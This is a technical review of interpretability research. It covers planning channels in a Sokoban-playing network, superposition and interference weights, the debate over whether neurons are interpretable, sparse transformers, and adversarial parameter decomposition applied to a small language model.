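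Other kernels copy the chosen box paths into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. These channels add the route from the agent to the box. The next-move channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square.

### Tests of the account

If the path channels store the plan, removing what they have stored should do more damage than doing the same to the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of one group of channels at each step with those the network would compute from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the board, but they lost anything built up over earlier moves.

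| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, and clearing the path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the other group. The test measures only how important a channel's memory is. Clearing a channel that holds the next move can do no damage even if the channel is essential, because the network recomputes the move at every step. The 10.5% fall shows that some of the other channels also store something useful.

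The researchers then changed activations according to their labels, trying to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
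| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The next-move channels lead almost directly to the output, so their high scores are not surprising. For box moves, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. The probe's 82.5% is its best-case score, which counts a success if any alternative direction works, and the channel score likewise accepts any alternative action. The two studies may also have used levels of different difficulty. The advantage is much clearer for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the modest 53.2% to cases where the agent was pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels have no influence then.

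The researchers tested backtracking by making the negative activations at a wall positive. In a hand-made level, the network's planned path then went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit at moments in 512 levels when a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative when the network selects another direction or when a move would trap a box, so negative activations at obstacles explain only part of the weakening in those channels.

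To test for competition between routes, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally, one route's activation faded within a few steps. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence about those particular weights, but it comes from a single level.

### Strengthening the kernels to solve larger boards

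If these kernels lengthen paths, larger weights should make the paths reach further. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on boards much larger than those in training. The network's earlier layers work on a board of any size because they apply the same kernels to every square. The final part accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that predicts the network's next move with 77.9% accuracy.

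The unedited network failed on a 40 by 40 level, which has 16 times the area of a training board, because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Each layer receives activations through kernels from the neighbouring layer and from its own previous tick. When the researchers multiplied these kernels by a constant, the paths reached further and the agent solved the level.

The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the level. A figure in the appendix also shows the agent stuck in a loop on that level at 1.4, with chaotic activations. The smaller factor is therefore the safer choice for a replication.

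The exact factor could matter because its effect compounds with each square. Suppose, for illustration, that a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, so about 1% is left after 20 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share to 96% per square, which leaves 44% after 20 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activation grows as it spreads, and even weak or mistaken paths could become strong. Any network that works this way has some limit beyond which strengthening the kernels does harm.

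The appendix reports two families of hand-made levels.

| Level family | Largest board solved with original weights | Largest board solved after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | 15 × 15 | 25 × 25 |
| Backtracking | 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 |

Taufeeque and colleagues do not report a solve rate for the edited network over a larger set of levels. The edit might help with long corridors but hurt on ordinary puzzles, where a wrong path has to fade quickly.

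The edit was also broader than the explanation behind it, because it strengthened all the kernels that carry activations between channels, including those for competition and those of the unlabelled channels. Scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well, as did scaling every weight in the network. If longer paths were all that mattered, scaling the path-channel kernels should have been enough. The other kernels may need to be strengthened along with them to keep the network balanced. The result supports the general prediction that stronger connections carry plans further, but it doesn't isolate the extension kernels as the cause.

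### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The weights show that the network develops competing paths and keeps the strongest, which the probes had missed. It is less clear whether a path's strength estimates its value.

One experiment suggests that the network often doesn't choose a route for being shorter. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route two, the network chose the shorter one. Training penalises every step, yet the path channels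 do not seem to represent length. In ordinary play, the agent usually takes short routes because short paths connect sooner.

Evidence from the weights suggested that this was not a preference for short routes, although it would look like one in behavioural tests on normal levels. A test from an unusual starting state confirmed this reading of the weights, but in only one level. The difference is harmless here, but a similar shortcut in a more important task could lead to goal misgeneralisation.

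In conference slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The network fits a broad definition because it builds alternatives, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. Under the stricter 2024 definition, the case depends on whether path strength counts as an evaluation of outcomes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, uses more careful terms. Its title and abstract no longer use the term "value function", and the abstract describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the algorithm as "planning-like".

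### How complete and how general the account is

The account leaves some behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the known mechanisms don't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction. These behaviours may involve the 21 unlabelled channels, which the researchers think matter more on difficult levels.

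The analysis also simplifies the labelled parts by mostly ignoring the cell state, a second set of memory values in each layer. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered performance by 21%, so the network uses more than the described procedure to solve levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. They classified the new channels with an automatic labeller, which had an F1 score of 73.7% (a measure that counts both missed and false labels). It again found channels for each direction, and the averaged kernels between them again extended paths. Most of the networks also showed competition between directions. The procedure is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the replication covers only the structure, because they do not report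 clearing the path channels or scaling the kernels in these four networks.

All five networks share a design that makes them unusually easy to read, because each channel is a map of the board and a person can watch a path form in it. Many channels are shifted by a square or two, but the researchers could measure and correct the shift. A language model has no such map, and superposition may make its activations even harder to read. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they used probes and did not trace the procedure in the weights.

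Even in this favourable case, most individual kernels do not show a clean pattern. To display a linear extension kernel, the researchers corrected for the shifts and averaged the kernels between many channels with the same label. They needed the channel labels, which came from activations, to know which kernels to average. Someone who looked at a single kernel in the weight file would probably not recognise its part in the procedure.

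## Whether individual weights and neurons can be read directly

Language models lack the board-shaped channels that made the Sokoban network readable. Researchers disagree about whether a person can read a language model's neurons and weights one at a time.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the usual reason for doubting that individual weights and neurons can be read directly. Suppose a network has to record whether a text is about French, code or chess, but has only two activations. It can represent the topics as three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart.

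French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how strongly a topic is present by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers for that topic and adding the products. For a text about French, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for French, −0.5 for code and −0.5 for chess. Perpendicular directions would avoid these unwanted overlaps, but only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. With three, at least one overlap is always 0.5 or more in size.

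A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network can still recover any single topic perfectly. If a text is about both French and code, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each topic registers at half strength. The arrangement therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a small network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network gave each neuron one feature and did not represent the other features. As the features became rarer, it began to use arrangements in which features share neurons, including this triangle.

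The overlaps also connect unrelated topics and words. Suppose the network learns in training that the word "whereas" is less likely in texts about French. The score for "whereas" then gets the weights (−1, 0), which lower it by 1 for French. The same weights raise it by 0.5 for code and by 0.5 for chess, although nothing in the training data linked either topic to that word. Someone reading the weights would see a fairly strong connection from code to "whereas" and could not tell from its size that it was a by-product of what the network learned about French.

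### Interference in a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found connections like this in a network they trained. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and has one layer and 2.9 million weights. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, it keeps a list of 256 numbers called the residual stream, and every part of the model takes its input from this list and adds its output to it. The 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary have to share those 256 dimensions.

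A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream, such as the effect of 0.5 from code to "whereas". The researchers wanted units with clear meanings, so they replaced the model's 1,024 neurons with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them using 4,096 features that are mostly inactive. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, text positions, features and output scores. There were 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model.

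Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because its other paths give "utions" low scores, while every path gives "E" a fairly high one.

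#### Scoring each weight

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to a token's score, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

Here s is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives the token. With s = 1, a weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08. The smaller weight is 10,000 times as effective because its token is a plausible continuation.

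A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. The "utions" weight is harmful, but it is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text. The researchers used a billion tokens to estimate it for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

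#### What mattered and what remained

In the sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large virtual weight does not reliably indicate an important connection. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

The researchers then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

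| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.070 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 7% on average, a small drop given that 85% of the connections were removed. But the remaining 50 million connections are still 17 times the number of weights in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original number, performance fell badly. Ranking by helpfulness might work better, since the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpful effect. But finding those weights would require measuring every one, and removing many at once could have effects that don't appear when they are removed singly.

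Even an important weight can be hard to interpret alone. One feature is active on line breaks in lists of program declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but attention, the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens, supplies position inputs that roughly cancel their effect. Reading those weights alone could therefore wrongly suggest that position triggers the feature. Attention also supplies information that the text is code, and strong negative weights stop the feature from responding to other blank space. Turner and colleagues found this by recording the feature's inputs on real text.

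Some researchers suspect that units other than individual weights and neurons would give a simpler description of the network. One candidate method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights themselves into components.

The scores also depend on the text used to compute them, which limits their use for predicting behaviour in new conditions. A connection that does nothing on ordinary text could matter on an unusual input that makes its target plausible. The pruned model was tested only on new text from the same collection, so its small rise in loss is weak evidence of how it would perform on such inputs. Researchers also cannot delete a single virtual weight from the weight file, because each one is a product of several of the model's original weights.

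### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this explanation was a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples.

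Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of unrelated features in a neuron to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron first detects one feature and later detects related ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its final list of triggers looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't followed its training.

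His best evidence against superposition comes from image models. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After he added newer design improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated things, those neurons should have been the hardest to interpret.

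Cammarata's preliminary estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model, tools and criteria.

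#### How thresholds change the estimate

The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so lowering the cut-off changes it from a neuron with one topic to one with several related topics.

The type of cut-off matters too. Suppose that 10,000 tokens in a collection of a billion are about the Titanic. The top 0.1% of activations covers a million tokens, so at least 99% of them are about something else. A cut-off at half of the neuron's maximum activation might leave almost only tokens about the Titanic.

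A researcher also has to decide what counts as one job, such as whether responding to the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. Tools can also introduce errors. Cammarata's tool wrongly listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only earlier text, while the neuron was often predicting that the word "boat" would come next. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any of these figures as precise.

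The larger difficulty is that people can find a connection between almost any two things if they look for one. A description is more convincing if it predicts activations that its author has not seen.

### Tests and replies

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

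Using random text makes this test fairly easy, because a passage about the Titanic is easier to tell apart from a recipe than from a passage about another ship. The accuracy could also be misleading for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, about 98% of the judge's positive predictions on ordinary text will be false alarms.

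In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron token by token. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand the choice of one word. The reply does not yet test the 90% estimate, for which a labelling study is planned.

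*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support for Cammarata using a different kind of evidence, namely what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model looks polysemantic from its inputs but has a simple effect on the output. It adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

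*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes three other researchers' objections to the essay's broader conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict the 90% estimate, because someone can identify a neuron's main function without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that the importance of such combinations is an open question.

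### Naming a neuron and predicting behaviour

The corridor policy shows why a correct description of a unit may not predict the agent's behaviour. A researcher who studied unit A's activations in the training corridors would describe it as "target to the right" in both the door-follower and the coin-follower. Only the incoming weights show where each agent will go when the coin and the door are apart.

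Most of the tests on language models concern the names given to neurons. Detecting which passages activate a neuron does not establish how the model will use the activation, or whether the neuron's description still holds on unusual inputs. The simulation test comes closer to establishing how the model uses the activation because it measures the model's own predictions. A preliminary note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) addresses this use directly, reporting that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

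Neurons may also be easy to interpret even if the connections between them are hard to read. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). She argues that the residual stream needs it much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This would reconcile much of the evidence. The connection from "IN" to "utions" passes through the residual stream and involves no neurons, so it can exist even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Predicting behaviour from weights would still require separating the real connections from the interference.

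### Training transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to prevent the tangle during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which the vast majority of weights are zero, which leaves fewer paths to follow. If every unit has 1,000 incoming connections, tracing an output back through three layers involves a billion paths. With five connections per unit, it involves 125. Sparsity also discourages shared directions. In the earlier example, detecting French takes one nonzero weight, while detecting code takes two.

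OpenAI researchers took a sparse model and removed every part that a narrow task did not need. The remaining circuits were simpler than those from an ordinary dense model. In a post, the team describes many of them as simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard, down to individual neurons.

According to Turner and colleagues' summary, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models improved this trade-off. The OpenAI team calls sparse models extremely expensive to train and run, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will train leading models this way. The method also produces a new model, so it does not explain an existing one.

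A small circuit may not explain even the sparse model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results and found evidence that the circuits can differ from the model's real computation. Pruning leaves a small set of parts that can do the task, but the full model may do it another way. A researcher could therefore understand every part of the circuit and still wrongly predict how the model behaves on inputs outside the task.

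## Splitting a small language model's weights into working parts

A small circuit can perform a task without matching the full model's computation, and interference makes single weights hard to interpret. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both problems. It splits a trained model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, then removes the parts that are supposedly unnecessary for a given input and checks whether the output stays the same.

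In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights that they trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and neuron layers, but not the table that links tokens to vectors, which holds about 39 million of the weights.

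### Two ways to split one matrix

VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix takes the dot product of the input activations with its read vector, then outputs its write vector multiplied by the result.

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 1) and the input (1, 1) into (4, 4). The table shows two ways to split this matrix into two rank-one pieces.

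| Split | Piece | Read vector | Write vector | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| First | B | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Second | C | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Second | D | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Both splits add up to the same matrix. The first is better if the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is better if they contain only (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each input then needs just one piece. VPD looks for the split that needs the fewest pieces per input on the data it receives.

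Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents. Their method can also group pieces from several matrices into larger parameter components, but they rarely used the groups because most pieces were already interpretable. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

### Four aims and five loss terms

Training adjusts the read and write vectors together with a helper network that uses the model's activations to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 0 means that removing any share of the piece should not affect the output, and 1 means the whole piece has to stay.

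| Aim | What the loss penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces sum to the original weights | Squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces | 10,000,000 |
| Few pieces matter on any input | Total importance | 0.0002 |
| Unneeded pieces can go in any combination | Change in output after random removals | 0.5 |
| Unneeded pieces can go in any combination | Change in output after the most harmful removals found | 0.5 |
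| Each piece is simple | Pieces that matter on many tokens | 0.0001 |

To test removals, the program multiplies each piece by a number that depends on its importance:

multiplier = importance + (1 − importance) × r

Here r lies between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one with importance 0.6 keeps at least 60%, and one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The program then uses the KL divergence to measure how much the output probabilities differ from those of the original model. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

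A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. The last penalty discourages this. If a piece matters on N tokens in a batch, the penalty is roughly N × log₂(1 + N). The penalty is 666 for one piece that matters on 100 tokens, but totals 567 for two pieces that matter on 50 tokens each. Total importance is 100 either way, so without this penalty, separating the two jobs would not reduce the loss.

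### What the earlier methods could do

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then trained the k components with the highest estimates to reproduce the output by themselves. In three toy models, APD recovered the mechanisms the researchers expected, with small errors. One of these models computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons.

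APD was impractical for larger models because every component was as big as the whole network. For a model with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would take 670 billion numbers. APD also worked only for a narrow range of k, and nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance. Gradient-based estimates of how much a component matters can be wrong too.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these faults with a method called SPD, which introduced the rank-one pieces, the learned importances and the random removals. In toy models of superposition, SPD found the correct directions almost perfectly, and the lengths of its vectors were within about 3% of the true values, while APD's had been about 10% too short. SPD also handled two toy models that APD could not, though some of its results varied with the random starting values.

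SPD's random removals were not a strict enough test for language models. In a decomposition trained without an adversary, the researchers could find supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

### Why an adversary chooses the removals

Random removals can miss such failures because their effects tend to cancel. Suppose the helper network marks 100 pieces as unneeded, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to the score for the word "her" and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged, and scaling each piece by a random multiplier typically shifts it by only about 0.3. But removing just the 50 negative pieces raises the score by 5, which multiplies the odds of "her" by almost 150.

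VPD therefore uses an optimiser as an adversary. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts the values of r in the direction that changes the output most, and VPD trains the pieces to be robust to those removals.

Requiring every combination to work also rules out decompositions that only memorise the training data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, with exactly the weights needed to produce the right output there, and mark every other piece as unneeded. It would fit the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails the requirement because the unneeded pieces can be restored in any combination, and their added outputs would make the result wrong.

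Testing a decomposition against an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, inactive computations add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, as the 100 pieces did. An adversary that can choose its removals to suit a single text can always make this noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. Removals that exploit chance noise in one text should usually fail on the others, while a systematic fault will show up in many.

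### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The researchers gave VPD 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 pieces mattered for each token, or 2.1% of those in use. The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different pieces present. The last column gives the share of its training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

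| Pieces present | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removals of unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost exactly. Keeping only those with some importance on the current token raises the loss by 0.23, so the probability of the correct token falls by about 21% on average. The model's text usually still looks similar, but the selected pieces perform only as well as the original model did early in training.

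### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders, like the one in the interference study, are trained to imitate a model's neurons, whereas VPD's pieces come from the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders that each imitate one layer and others whose features write to several layers.

With transcoders trained the usual way, to match each layer's activations, VPD gave a smaller rise in loss for the same number of active parts. This held for three different ways of counting the parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in a test of final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones beat VPD, raising the loss by as little as 0.18. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. (These figures are higher than the 0.23 above, although that test also covered the attention layers, so the two evaluations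 probably differ in some other way.)

Transcoders trained on the original model's activations lost their advantage when they received activations that already contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. They then raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's result hardly changed. This stability matters for predicting behaviour in new conditions, although the test used the same kind of text and changed only how the researchers ran the replacement parts.

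To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Ignoring these importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

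Larger transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on how many the researcher allows. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether the researchers allowed half or four times as many as in the main run. When they compared small and large versions of each method, 57% of features in the smaller single-layer transcoders had more than one close match in the larger version, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces. The steady count is stronger evidence than the match rates, because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run.

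VPD also works on attention layers, where earlier methods have struggled. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses query and key matrices to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and value and output matrices to determine what information to bring forward. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important on nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that showed it, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect. Because this mechanism spans several heads, studying one head at a time would reveal only part of it.

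### From "princess" to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. To trace how, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated the direct influence of each piece on later ones:

influence = change in the later piece per unit of the earlier one × activation of the earlier piece × its importance

They then searched for the smallest set of pieces that kept "her" likely under both random and adversarial removals. This left 150 pieces, with two main pathways. One carries information from "princess":

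1. A piece in the first layer responds to the word "princess".
2. This activates a second piece in the same layer, which responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated text.
3. A value piece in the last attention layer picks up the signal, and attention carries it forward to "lost". The key piece involved is important on almost every token, so the model seems to be using its general habit of copying from the previous token.
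4. An output piece in the same attention layer raises the score for "her".

The other pathway starts at "lost". Pieces in the first layer respond to the verb, and pieces in the third layer then make a pronoun more likely. The first pathway indicates that the pronoun should be feminine.

When the researchers removed the piece in step 4 from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his". They also traced "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 pieces for "her", 95 appeared at the same positions in the graph for "his", including the pathway from the verb. The pieces that carry femaleness were absent, and those that carried information from "prince" were less specific to one gender. This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something signals a woman. To test this, they ran the princess sentence with only six core pieces from the prince sentence, and the model predicted "his".

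#### Six pieces or 150

Without the adversary, the search finds a much simpler circuit of six pieces, which predicts "her" with a probability of 89.5%, higher than the full model's. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But when the adversary can bring back some of the supposedly unneeded pieces, the probability falls below 0.05%.

The six pieces can produce the right word, but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the model from predicting something else. Many other methods for finding circuits also test only one way of removing the rest of the network, so they may have the same fault.

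Even the 150 pieces are incomplete. They predict "her" with near certainty when run alone, but with a probability of only 44.3% under adversarial removals. The influence scores show which pieces affect which others but not how those effects combine, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Rewriting the model's emoticons

If a piece carries out one small computation, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Colons and semicolons have many other uses, so the edit's effect had to depend on context.

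They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed just one of them. They kept its read vector, so it would still respond to the same contexts, and replaced its write vector with one that affects the score for "o":

new write vector = −α × (direction that raises "o")

The minus sign is needed because this piece's reading is negative on emoticons. For example, if α is 3 and the reading is −2, the piece adds 6 units in the direction of "o". The researchers expected "o" to become likely after the start of an emoticon and other text to stay much the same.

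The edit made the model predict "o" in the intended places. The researchers measured side effects as the change in output probabilities on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset where the piece was not important. They compared the edit with adapters trained to do the same job while changing other predictions as little as possible.

| Adapter's training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects in the whole dataset |
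|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter did better | Hand edit did better |
| 947 | Adapter did better | Adapter did better |

The hand edit is therefore most useful when training examples are scarce. It is also easier to understand, because it changes one vector for a stated reason. Some of its side effects may come from the model's last layer, which also receives the altered activations.

The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. They also used the edited piece to find the emoticons for training the adapters and measuring success. If the piece misses some emoticons, a failure to change them would not have counted against the edit. A better test would use an independently compiled list of emoticons.

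*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an account of a hackathon project, adds a little evidence from the same model and decomposition. Fine-tuning worked better when the author restricted it to the one piece whose description mentioned only German. The author chose the piece by its description, so the description was useful here, though this is a single exploratory case.

### Whether the pieces are the model's real mechanisms

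The interventions show that some pieces have the effects their descriptions imply. In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket. Removing two pieces that raise the score for ">" lowered that symbol's probability from 54.7% to 4.6%, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. It seems to have kept the information that something was open but lost which symbol would close it. Several results count against the stronger claim that the model consists of these pieces and no others.

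#### Robustness to stronger adversaries

The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The adversary changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step search finds removals that are far more harmful than replacing the model's predictions with uniform guesses. These removals affect only pieces that the helper network had marked as at least partly unneeded.

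Some of this damage may come from harmless noise that the adversary lines up, but no one knows how robust a correct decomposition should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals people would realistically make. That is reasonable for planned edits, but less reassuring for someone trying to rule out unexpected behaviour.

#### Different runs, different pieces

If the model has one correct set of mechanisms, repeated runs of VPD should find it. The researchers ran each method five times with different random starting values and matched each part to the most similar part from another run. A similarity of 1 means two parts point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

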